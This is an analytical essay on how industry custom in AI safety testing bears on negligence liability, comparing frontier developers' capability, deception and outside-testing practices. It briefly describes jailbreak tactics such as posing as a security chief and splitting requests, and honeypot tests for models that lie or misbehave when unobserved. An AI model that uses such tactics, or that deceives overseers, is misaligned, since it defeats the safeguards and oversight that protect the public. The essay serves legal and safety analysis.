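# How customary practice in AI evaluation becomes a legal and normative standard

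## The basics of negligence law and AI safety testing

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that lets people claim compensation for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. It applies to drivers, surgeons, landlords and companies that build artificial intelligence. When an injured person sues an AI company, the company may answer that it tested its model before release the way its competitors test theirs. In *Negligence & AI*, an article from the law firm Hogan Lovells, Och expects defendants to argue that they followed prevailing practices, that no settled industry standard existed at the time, and that the plaintiff is judging them with hindsight.

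Industry practice is a somewhat persuasive measure of reasonable care. A company that tests its AI systems as its informed rivals do is at least not an outlier, and jurors who know nothing about AI may have no other standard to apply. However, all of these companies may be testing too little.

### What the plaintiff has to prove

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm is of a kind for which courts award damages.

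Duty is rarely hard to establish when someone has suffered bodily injury or property loss. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, owes that duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers. The duties are narrower for emotional harm and damage to reputation. Courts also sometimes limit the general duty for policy reasons, as some have done for gun makers whose customers foreseeably misuse the guns. It is unclear whether courts will do the same for AI developers, and the states may well disagree.

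Breach means failing to take reasonable care, which is the care a person of ordinary prudence would take in the defendant's position. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) traces this "reasonable person" standard to *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837. A man kept a haystack despite his neighbors' repeated warnings that it would catch fire, and when it did, the fire spread to nearby buildings. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgment, but the judges held that this was not the test. In the same way, a developer's sincere confidence in its safety tests is not a defense.

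Hurwitz and Lu add that if the man had followed common practice in managing his hay, he would probably have escaped liability even if it had burned. This is their inference, since the court was not deciding such a case. It shows how custom, meaning what most members of a trade actually do, enters the law as evidence of what a prudent person would have done.

Prudence involves a comparison of costs and risks. Judge Learned Hand put the comparison into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is careless if

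B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it and L the size of the loss. For a precaution that only lowers the risk, P becomes the amount by which it lowers it. Suppose a safety test costs $400,000 and would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The expected saving is $1 million, so on this reckoning a developer that skips the test is careless. Jurors rarely see the formula, and nobody has reliable values of P for a new AI model. Still, the competitors' behavior is not one of its terms. What competitors do can matter only as evidence about the terms, for instance that the test costs more than the plaintiff supposes, or that nobody in the field knew of the danger.

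Och thinks causation may be the hardest element for plaintiffs in AI cases. A model's workings are opaque, its output varies with the prompt, and updates can make it difficult to establish which version caused the harm. A plaintiff who alleges inadequate testing must also show that the missing test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have changed the model or held it back, and that this would have prevented her injury. Sometimes she will not even know whom to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that when a thief uses a model to steal a bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. If the thief's misuse was unforeseeable, courts generally treat it as breaking the chain of causation. Developers will struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, because many of them have publicly warned about it.

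Damage is easy to identify when a person is injured or a machine is ruined, but much harder when a model distorts an election or fills the internet with falsehoods, because no single plaintiff has a concrete loss to bring to court.

In an American trial, the judge decides whether a duty exists. The jury decides whether the defendant breached it, whether the breach caused the harm, and how much money is due, unless the evidence would allow reasonable jurors only one answer. English judges decide nearly all negligence claims without a jury and give written reasons, whereas American juries don't explain their verdicts. If an American jury finds that a developer tested too little, other developers may not know which test was missing.

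A scenario from van der Merwe and colleagues shows why disputes about testing tend to center on breach. A company releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it. Within months a criminal uses the model to build a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself, and the worm does millions of dollars of damage. The damage is obvious, a duty is likely, and the scenario stipulates that the criminal could not have succeeded without the model, or against reasonably effective safeguards. The remaining dispute is whether the company's evaluation was careful enough. That conclusion depends heavily on the stipulation about causation, which the company would contest hard in a real lawsuit. The prediction also rests on doctrine rather than decided cases, since in 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models.

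Besides negligence, plaintiffs commonly bring claims under consumer protection statutes and product liability law, which in some states depends less on how careful the maker was.

### What safety testing consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Developers use several kinds, along with documents and outside checks that are often called testing too.

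A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. For example, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump's Executive Order 14409, directs federal agencies to develop classified benchmarks of models' hacking abilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

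Tests for dangerous capabilities are narrower. They check whether a model could help someone do a particular kind of serious damage. Researchers might ask a model to write a computer worm and then test, on isolated machines, whether the worm works. This testing is itself risky. In another scenario from van der Merwe and colleagues, the worm escapes through a gap in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines, and the company may be liable for the escape. A developer's duty of care therefore covers how it conducts tests as well as how much testing it does.

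In red-teaming, testers try to provoke behavior that the developer has tried to prevent. Say a model refuses to explain how to break into a bank's network. The tester asks again while posing as the bank's head of security, then splits the request into ten harmless-looking pieces. If one of these attempts works, the tester has found a weakness for the developer to fix.

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and their results. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 described how outside experts had probed the model and what they got it to produce. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a test finds one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to stronger safeguards once its models passed set capability thresholds.

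Third-party evaluators are organizations outside the developer that test its models or check its tests. The US government has one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks before release. CIO Dive reported that NIST announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and later took the announcement down. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Those agreements also left out some frontier developers.

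Even an outside evaluator can have no one checking its decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the executive order the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The federation would give the assessment to federally funded research centers, which do not depend on developers' money.

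AI safety testing covers so many activities that "we tested it" can describe very different amounts of work. Two companies may both report red-teaming when one gave six specialists three months and the other gave a few contractors a weekend. If testers fail to draw out a dangerous ability, that proves only that they did not manage it with the time and tools they had. To judge breach, a jury would need to hear who ran the tests, on which version of the model, for how long, and what the company did with the results.

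Och warns that plaintiffs may also use a company's internal policies and public statements against it, by arguing that the company set itself a duty and then failed to meet it. She advises companies to keep such policies realistic and to show that they follow them.

### Three questions inside "industry standard"

"Industry standard" can mean custom, or it can mean a consensus standard, a written specification that members of a standards body have agreed on, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on the management of AI systems. People also use it loosely for the legal standard of care, the level of care against which a court measures the defendant. Hurwitz and Lu observe that a standard may describe practice or prescribe it, and lawyers and company spokespeople switch easily between the two meanings.

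A developer that calls its testing "industry standard" conflates three questions: what developers do, what the law requires of them, and what they ought to do. What developers do is a question of fact, which can be investigated through system cards, company records and employee testimony. Courts and legislatures decide what the law requires. What developers ought to do is a moral and technical question, and the answer may require more than a court would enforce.

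American courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as conclusive proof of it, a position they usually trace to the 1932 tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper*. If every frontier developer checked only in English whether its model would help with chemical weapons, English-only testing would be the custom. The public uses these models in dozens of languages, though, so a jury could still find that a prudent developer would have tried others. A cautious company may also run more tests than reasonable care requires. Developers may have good reason to test even for harms that negligence law does not reach, such as election propaganda, which leaves no plaintiff with a loss she can sue over.

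For AI, even the factual question is unsettled. Hurwitz and Lu place the technology in a "pre-standard" phase, with no uniform measures of performance and no mature set of insurers or certifiers. Standards bodies are writing specifications before there has been much experience with accidents. With railroads, accidents and lawsuits came first. The Master Car Builders' Association then developed technical standards for couplers and brakes, and Congress later made such standards part of federal law. In the early AI cases, some plaintiffs argue that the lack of a safeguard was negligent in itself, and defendants reply that no accepted standard required one.

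That reply sits awkwardly beside the claim to have followed prevailing practice. The less settled the practice, the less there was to follow.

### Why the question falls to the courts

Congress could settle much of this by statute but had not done so as of early December 2026. No general federal law specifies which safety tests frontier developers must run. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c) that part of the order cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. In July the Congressional Research Service listed mandatory testing before release among the matters Congress might consider. It also reported that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities,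 so the government can evidently intervene without prescribing tests in advance.

Courts can make little use of the voluntary scheme because its benchmarks are classified, and a jury can hardly judge a developer against a test that nobody may describe in open court. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported before the November elections that the White House had shared an outline with a handful of companies but had not published the specifics.

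There are many proposals for federal AI safety rules. According to Capitol Releases, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had come out of committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Senate negotiators were drafting a federal duty of care for AI firms (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). OpenAI itself asked Congress for mandatory testing protocols and independent assessment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). After the midterms, Smith (2026) still described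 a federal standard in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* as something the new Congress could bring.

Some states have passed laws on frontier models. Where no such law applies, the general duty of reasonable care has to fill the gap, and van der Merwe and colleagues consider it a useful stopgap. Courts can judge each case on its facts without waiting for a regulator to update its rules, and an industry would find dozens of separate court systems harder to capture than one agency. But if van der Merwe and colleagues had to choose between tort liability and regulation, they would probably choose regulation, because most tort claims settle before a court rules on them, and a company can't pay more than it is worth, so the threat of damages stops being an effective deterrent for the largest catastrophes.

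Lawsuits are also slow. A case about a model released in 2026 may reach a jury in 2030, when the model's tests look primitive, and the jurors will have to decide what a prudent developer would have done given what was known in 2026. Jurors in another state may hear the same evidence and disagree.

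## What counts as a custom and how it is proved

A developer that relies on industry practice has to show the jury what the practice was, as does a plaintiff who says the developer fell short of it. The two may mean different things by "custom". Rothman (2007), in *The Questionable Use of Custom in Intellectual Property*, collects legal scholars' definitions, which range from ordinary business practices to social norms to uses of land older than anyone can remember. For negligence, it is enough to define custom narrowly as what most members of a trade do, whether or not it is written down.

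### Custom and its neighbors

A model that refuses to discuss biological weapons may still contain a good deal of information about them, and someone may later find a way around the refusals. A developer can check for this information by training the refusals out of a copy and having biologists question the copy. We will call this the unlocked test and assume, for illustration, that five companies train frontier models.

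Running the unlocked test is a custom if most of the five companies do it, even if they don't think highly of it. A lawyer proves the custom with records and testimony about what the companies did.

If biosecurity specialists recommend the test, it is a best practice, even if only one company runs it. A best practice is easy to mistake for a custom when a trade group publishes it. In 2005 several filmmakers' associations issued a statement of best practices on when documentaries may use other people's work without permission. Rothman objects that the associations consulted few individual filmmakers and that most filmmakers still asked for permission. A court would therefore have been wrong to treat the statement as a record of custom.

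A consensus standard can grow out of existing practice. Hurwitz and Lu recount that Adobe released the PDF file format in 1993 and that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) finished making it a formal standard only in 2008. But a committee could also publish a specification for the unlocked test before any company had run one. Companies may ignore such a document unless a law, contract or court makes it binding, though an insurer or a large customer can make ignoring it expensive.

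An internal policy is a rule one company sets for itself. If companies promise the unlocked test in all five safety frameworks, that is decent evidence of a custom, but companies don't always follow their policies.

The state of the art is the most advanced method available at the time. The unlocked test may have been the state of the art when one company invented it. If a rival then finds a better method, such as watching novices attempt harmless laboratory work with the model's help, the unlocked test can be customary even though it is out of date.

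These labels affect what a party has proved. A specialist panel's recommendation shows that people in the field knew of the danger, and a single company's use of the test shows that it was feasible, but neither shows that most developers ran the test.

### When a regular practice becomes a rule

The traditional account of binding custom, which is most prominent in international law, requires both regular behavior (*usus*) and a belief among the people who engage in it that the law requires it (*opinio juris*). In 1985 the International Court of Justice treated this as axiomatic. If all five companies run the unlocked test because it is cheap and interesting, they have not created a binding custom under this account.

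Postema (2012), in *Custom, Normative Practice, and the Law*, calls this the "additive" conception and argues that adding belief to behavior does not produce a norm. He starts from the point that any set of actions fits an indefinite number of rules. If the five companies have tested every model so far, they may be following the rule "test every model", "test every model more capable than the last", or "test while the biologists are under contract". Their record fits all three rules, so an observer can't tell from it which future omission would be a violation.

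Belief does not establish a custom either. If five companies each decide privately that they must run the test, they have five similar resolutions but no common rule. And if each company is the only judge of its own compliance, it cannot distinguish following its rule from merely thinking that it does, so someone else must be able to say that it made a mistake. Postema adds that people who share a practice often disagree about what it requires. If a custom existed only where everyone had the same rule in mind, every such disagreement would prove that there was no custom, even though disagreement is a normal part of having rules.

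He proposes to look at what participants do with the practice. People who follow a custom commit themselves to judging some conduct correct and other conduct mistaken, acting on those judgments, challenging people who fall short, and accepting the same criticism themselves. By contrast, a worker who enters a cold meat locker without a jacket breaks no norm, even though workers predictably put one on.

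Suppose one of the five companies releases a model without the unlocked test. If its rivals object, and the company answers that this model was too weak to need testing, both sides are treating the test as an obligation. If nobody remarks on the omission, the test was probably just a habit, like the jacket.

This is more convincing as an account of how norms work than as a procedure for a trial. Postema concedes that a legal system may use the additive test as a proxy, though he thinks this creates problems for the system. He also says that his account is formal. It describes what it is for a practice to have norms, and whether anyone ought to obey them needs a separate argument. Five companies could, for example, hold one another strictly to a bad rule. Negligence law does not require a binding custom, because a common precaution is evidence of reasonable care even if every company that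 takes it regards it as optional.

The dispute matters more for tests that companies run for publicity or legal protection. On the additive view, a company that runs the unlocked test to impress journalists does not believe that the law requires it, so its conduct contributes nothing to a binding custom. To establish this, a court would have to work out what a company with thousands of employees believes. On Postema's view, a company that advertises its test to embarrass a rival, and later accepts the rival's criticism for skipping it, has taken on a commitment regardless of its motive.

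In a negligence case, a company's motive for running a test affects what the jury may infer from it. A test run for show still proves that the test was possible and roughly what it cost, which bears on the burden of precaution in Hand's formula. But it is only weak evidence that the company thought the danger was serious, and it is hardly evidence of care if the company designed the test to be easy to pass.

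Courts have made a similar distinction in the film industry, where studios often get written consent before using anything that resembles a real person's name. In *Polydoros v. Twentieth Century Fox*, which Rothman cites, the plaintiff argued that a studio had been negligent in using his identity without getting this customary consent. A California appeals court said the custom showed only that many filmmakers would rather pay a small sum up front than a fortune to defend meritless lawsuits.

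### What parties offer as proof

The best evidence on how litigants prove customs comes from contract law. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on which American states base their sales law, directs courts to read merchants' contracts in light of "usages of trade", practices so regular in a trade that the parties could expect them to apply to their deal. A party relying on a usage must prove it as a fact, and the Code's defenders assumed that parties would do so by calling experts or producing statistics.

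Bernstein (2015), in *Custom in the Courts*, examined how trade usage was proved in court. She took 173 sales cases, decided between 1970 and 2007, that a standard legal digest listed under the Code's trade usage provision. She wrote to at least one lawyer in each case asking for documents, searched the legal databases, and bought court files when they cost less than $150. She obtained much of the usage-related record for 63 cases, and the published opinion described the evidence in another 40. For the remaining 70 she could tell only what kind of issue the usage concerned, so her findings about proof rest on 103 cases.

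No one in these cases used statistics to show how often the trade followed the alleged practice. The parties mostly vouched for the custom themselves. Among the cases that went to trial with usage evidence, plaintiffs or their employees testified about the custom in 66 percent and defendants or their employees in 46 percent. In 63 percent, the court heard no other evidence of custom. Even where the court found that a usage existed, an outside witness had testified in only 31.5 percent of cases, and some of those witnesses were not experts. Parties offered trade codes or similar documents in 11 percent of the 103 cases, and courts admitted them in 6 percent.

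The testimony could be very thin. In *Spurgeon v. Jamieson Motors*, a Montana case about used farm machinery, the dealer's lawyer asked an employee with forty years in the business whether sellers customarily gave warranties on used combines. He said no, and said nothing more about the scope of the custom. A second employee agreed that the dealer's policy was pretty much standard in the trade. The court found that the custom existed.

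Better evidence did not clearly make courts more likely to find a usage. They found one in 85 percent of the trials in which only the parties and their employees testified about it, and in 73 percent of those with an outside witness or a trade code. The difference was not statistically significant. The most concrete proof came in six cases where a party produced contracts written by other firms in the industry. One software company, for example, submitted license agreements from fifteen developers.

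Bernstein could study only cases that left a published trace, and disputes that ended quietly may have involved more or different evidence. More than a third of the cases in which she could examine the evidence concerned agriculture. The parties would probably also contest custom harder in a negligence trial over a death than in a dispute over a potato contract. In about three quarters of her cases, one side offered evidence of a usage and the other raised only legal objections to it. Her percentages therefore do not predict what will happen in AI cases, but they do show how readily courts have accepted an insider's word. This matters for AI companies because the easiest witness for them to call is their own head of safety.

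Statistics would not always be an improvement. They are hard to collect because companies keep contracts confidential and worry that asking about competitors' practices will look anticompetitive. Even good data can mislead. Bernstein imagines a study of 100 contracts, each for the delivery of 100 bales of hay. The buyer accepted 80 bales in a third of them, 100 in another third, and 120 in the rest. A court might conclude that the hay trade allows a variation of 20 bales either way. But perhaps the parties were long-time trading partners who made up any shortfall the following month, and the buyers would have rejected a short delivery from a seller they did not expect to deal with again.

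A count of AI tests could mislead in the same way. Suppose the five companies released forty models in a year and ran the unlocked test on ten, and the other thirty were minor updates of models that had already been through the test. The custom is then to test every new model, and a company that released a new one untested broke with it. But someone who looked only at the count could conclude that skipping the test is customary.

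### Surveys instead of a single expert

Doctors' liability depends heavily on professional custom, so medicine has had more reason than most fields to look for good ways of proving it. Usually, each side hires an expert. Lawyers can interview several doctors until one agrees with them, and they coach the one they choose. Even an honest expert may not know how other doctors practice. Graber, Hartz and colleagues (2005), in *An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care*, cite an earlier study in which 64 percent of community physicians with unorthodox views believed their views were mainstream.

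In one lawsuit against an internist, the plaintiff's lawyer paid for a survey of the internist's peers after reading about the survey method in a trade journal. The case concerned a 35-year-old woman who had gone into the hospital with severe abdominal pain and died of what turned out to be a perforated ulcer.

Two physicians independently summarized the medical records and two others checked the summary, which left out the patient's death and the autopsy. The researchers drew 20 names at random from the Iowa Medical Society's list of 234 comparable doctors and offered each $50. Eighteen replied, and all of them said they would have ordered a CT scan, a surgical consultation or both when the patient arrived. The defendant had ordered neither. Sixteen, or 89 percent, rated the care below standard, as did all 16 academic physicians who received the same questionnaire. At the first hearing the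 defense asked to mediate a settlement, which the plaintiff's lawyer attributed to the strength of the survey.

The questionnaire used separate questions to measure custom and reasonable care. Asking doctors what they would have done measures custom, while asking them to rate the defendant's care measures what they consider reasonable. A single expert tends to conflate the two.

This was only one case, and 89 percent agreed. Graber and colleagues planned for a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, which is tolerable with that much agreement but too wide to be useful when opinion is split. Opinion was split in four actual cases from the earlier research, where between 37 and 62 percent of the doctors who responded thought the care reasonable. A survey also can't resolve a dispute about what happened, and the legal status of such surveys was unsettled when Graber and colleagues wrote.

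Doctors may also describe better care than they give. Meadow and Sunstein (2001), in *Statistics, Not Experts*, present evidence that individual doctors' judgments about the ordinary standard of care are wrong and too optimistic. *Statistics Not Memories* reports that experts' recollections of past steroid treatment for women in preterm labor are biased toward what later came to seem desirable. Both papers recommend data on what doctors actually did. Selecting expert witnesses at random stops lawyers from choosing them, but it does not correct a bias that most of the profession shares.

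Frontier AI has no list of 234 comparable developers. With five companies, a researcher would have to ask all of them or survey their safety staff individually. The staff could read a description of the model that omits the later accident and say which tests they would have run, but confidentiality agreements would keep many of them from answering frankly. A plaintiff can also subpoena the rivals' test records, which would show what they ran without relying on employees' memories, but the rivals would resist.

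### A test that three of five developers run

Suppose the records show that three of the five companies run the unlocked test. That is a majority, but it would disappear if just one of them stopped. Rothman offers six criteria for deciding how much weight a custom deserves. She devised them for copyright, patent and trademark disputes, though she thinks they can inform other areas of law.

| Criterion | No value | Highest value |
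|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The practice is unclear | Clear, long-standing and unanimously recognized |
| Motivation | Purely practical, such as avoiding lawsuits | A judgment about what is right |
| Representativeness | Only one interest shaped it | All affected interests shaped it |
| Against whom | People outside the group that developed it | Members of that group |
| To prove what | Market effects or efficiency | What the trade generally does |
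| Implications | A slippery slope | The best balance of competing interests |

Three out of five is middling at best as evidence of certainty, and much depends on whether the three do the same thing. If one company gives specialists six weeks with the unlocked model and another runs an automated quiz in an afternoon, they may have no common practice. Rothman thinks courts should lean toward finding no custom where the parties disagree about what it is. She gives the example of a lawsuit over film clips in a television tribute to Charlie Chaplin. The court relied on the networks' custom of paying for clips and overlooked a competing custom of not paying when the clips ran in news obituaries.

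Establishing motivation would require some investigation. If internal emails show that the three companies adopted the test on their lawyers' advice, to have something to show a jury, the test scores nothing on this criterion. If they adopted it because their scientists were worried, it scores well, and mixed motives score in between. How each company responded to a bad result would be better evidence than the emails.

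The practice is weakest on representativeness. The developers chose the test without input from the people an engineered disease would kill. Most industrial safety customs have the same weakness, since the victims are usually outside the industry.

Whom the custom is cited against depends on the lawsuit. An injured stranger had no part in creating the custom, so it carries no weight when a developer cites it against her. It carries the most weight if she sues one of the three companies for quietly dropping the test before a release, because she is holding that company to its own practice. The two companies that never ran the test are a harder case. The custom deserves some weight against them if they belong to a trade group that represented them in developing it.

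Rothman would generally reject a custom that completely fails any one criterion, which would rule out the unlocked test as proof that a developer took reasonable care. She makes an exception for parties whose shared practice amounts to something like a contract, and another for a custom offered only to show what a trade generally does, if the custom is certain enough. The plaintiff could use the second exception against the two companies that skipped the test, to show that developers knew how to run it and could afford to.

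American negligence law lets juries weigh customs that would fail several of these criteria, and some scholars, notably Richard Epstein, think it should defer to custom more than it does. A lawyer can still use Rothman's criteria to question a witness who testifies that everyone in the industry tests this way, by asking which companies do so, since when, for what reason, and who else had a say in the practice.

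## What AI developers test in common and where they differ

The larger American AI developers publish a good deal about their testing, and most of them test for the same few dangers, so some kinds of test can be called customary. A custom is much harder to find in how they run the tests, how they score them, or what they do about a bad result. A lawsuit over careless testing would probably be about those three things.

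### Counting the companies

Any claim about what most AI developers do depends on which developers are counted. METR, a donation-funded nonprofit evaluator, tracks developers' safety frameworks. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework, including Mistral of France and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) of China. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices.

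The broadest comparison of what companies do is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and is funded by donations, by far the largest from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Its staff gathered public documents on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and emailed each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each only in the domains they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

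Six of the Index's 37 indicators concern risk assessment. They cover tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard testers tried to draw those capabilities out, controlled trials with human participants, outside review of the company's own tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for reporting flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ on these indicators, Meta got a D+, and xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, got a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

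Grades are awkward evidence of a custom. The experts applied no fixed weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so Meta's D+ does not reveal which tests it ran. The institute also concedes that it cannot verify what companies report and has trouble telling a secretive company from a careless one. The Index is fairly good evidence of what each company has published.

Governments backed a third survey, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). According to the report, the countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England mandated the series, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full control of the content. The secretariat is in the UK's AI Security Institute, which itself tests models, and the contributors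 include an employee of Apollo Research, another evaluator. Professional testers know the subject best, but they also have some interest in concluding that testing matters.

Whether publishing a safety framework is customary depends on which companies one counts. Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published one, as had five of the nine companies in the Index, including all five American developers. A plaintiff suing an American developer that had no framework would compare it with those five. The developer would want to include Mistral and the Chinese companies, because it is easier to argue that a practice is not customary when only five of nine companies follow it.

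The frameworks also change too quickly to have settled into a custom. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them since February 2026. A lawyer who wants to hold Anthropic to its policy has to establish which version was in force when the model was released. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, some by making them depend on what competitors do.

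### Five practices compared

The table covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Z.ai. "Near-universal" means at least five of the six, "common" means three or four, and "rare" means one or two.

| Practice | Who does it | Main gap | How widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and cyber capability tests | The five American developers | xAI's tests are patchy; Z.ai has no framework | Near-universal |
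| Tests for deception | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta; Google DeepMind's framework covers misalignment | Little sign of it at xAI | Common |
| Risk review before internal use | Anthropic; Google DeepMind's framework covers internal use | OpenAI faulted for assessing risks afterward | Rare |
| Outside testing | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta; Google and xAI have agreements with the US government | The developer decides who gets access | Common |
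| Results published at release | Anthropic and OpenAI in detail; other American developers more briefly | Outsiders have no time to object before release | Near-universal |

Biological and cyber tests come closest to a custom. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 sorts biological danger into two levels: models that could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, and models that could help make a new one. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 at the first level because the model shared several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, out of the second. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches the company's "Critical" level for hacking if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI put at that level.

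OpenAI and Anthropic test for the same dangers but use their own scales, so a Critical rating from OpenAI doesn't show how Anthropic would rate the same model. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found more basic gaps at xAI: no data on whether its models could speed up AI research, and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. Following the custom of testing therefore doesn't ensure that a company has a plan for a model that fails.

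Anthropic has run a real test like the unlocked one in the earlier example. It put a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5, with reduced safety training, through a simulated covert influence campaign. It found the variant more capable than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

**Deception.** A developer that tests for deception puts the model in a staged situation and watches whether it lies, hides what it is doing or works against its instructions. Testers call the situation a honeypot if it tempts the model to misbehave while apparently unobserved. OpenAI uses honeypots. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it revised the card to clarify how the honeypots related to the model's training and which of its alignment tests it had built after training. These details matter because a model that behaves well in situations like those it was trained on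 may only have learned what is rewarded there, so a test it was not trained on is much better evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Chinese developers do not all lag behind US developers on safety. The Future of Life Institute says Alibaba Cloud is more open than its peers about its models' tendency toward misalignment, while it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, a US company.

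Anthropic relies on more than deception tests when it argues, in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely. It gives four grounds: its experience with earlier models, its work with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular way it trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment of them. A competitor could copy the assessment but would still lack the other three grounds, so the same test result may justify less confidence at that company.

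**Internal use.** Developers' own staff use new models before the public does, often with access to valuable code and computing power, so a model can do damage before the public knows about it. Anthropic describes a review process before internal deployment, and Google DeepMind has extended its framework to internal use. In July the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate these risks before broad internal use. OpenAI has since written that its Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, which moves toward that recommendation, at least for its most dangerous models.

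METR began a pilot in February 2026 to assess the risks of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Foxxelabs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Misalignment Risk Assessment Initiative*. If all four companies repeat the assessment regularly, the practice could become common within a year or two. One pilot is not enough to prove a custom, but a plaintiff could use it to show that all four companies knew about these risks.

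Outside testers can run new tests on a model or check the tests that its developer ran, and the Future of Life Institute scores the two separately. It also asks companies about their financial and commercial ties to evaluators, since an outside tester may still depend on the developer for money. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used outside testers, and OpenAI's broad use of them helped it score highest in the Index's risk-assessment domain. Apollo tested Meta's Muse Spark. The voluntary agreements with the American government cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

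Developers can also leave a regular tester out. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute the model before its launch on September 1, although similar American organizations got access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The system card for the next model, Mythos 5.2, again includes testing by the institute, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). On Postema's account of custom, people's reactions to the omission matter. Kelly reports fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers, which suggests that some observers had come to expect the institute to get access. Their expectation is weaker evidence of a custom than criticism from rival developers would be.

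**Publication.** A system card usually appears with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated the day Mythos 5.1 launched, so readers could not point out a missing test until some customers already had the model. OpenAI gave slightly more notice with Astra, announcing the Critical rating two days before it published the card. A card can also leave out a related model, as OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking left out GPT-5.4 Pro.

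The cards sometimes report unfavorable results. Anthropic reported that, when it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A defense lawyer would present this disclosure as openness, while a plaintiff's lawyer would use it as proof that the company knew of the weakness. Both would need to establish how the product behaved with its safeguards on, because customers did not use the configuration that was tested.

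### From a test score to a judgment about danger

Even a test that every developer runs may be a poor measure of the harm it is meant to prevent. Anthropic's biological exercise on Mythos 5.2 is among the more elaborate of its kind, but its results, which Mowshowitz quotes, are hard to interpret. In a scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario involving rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

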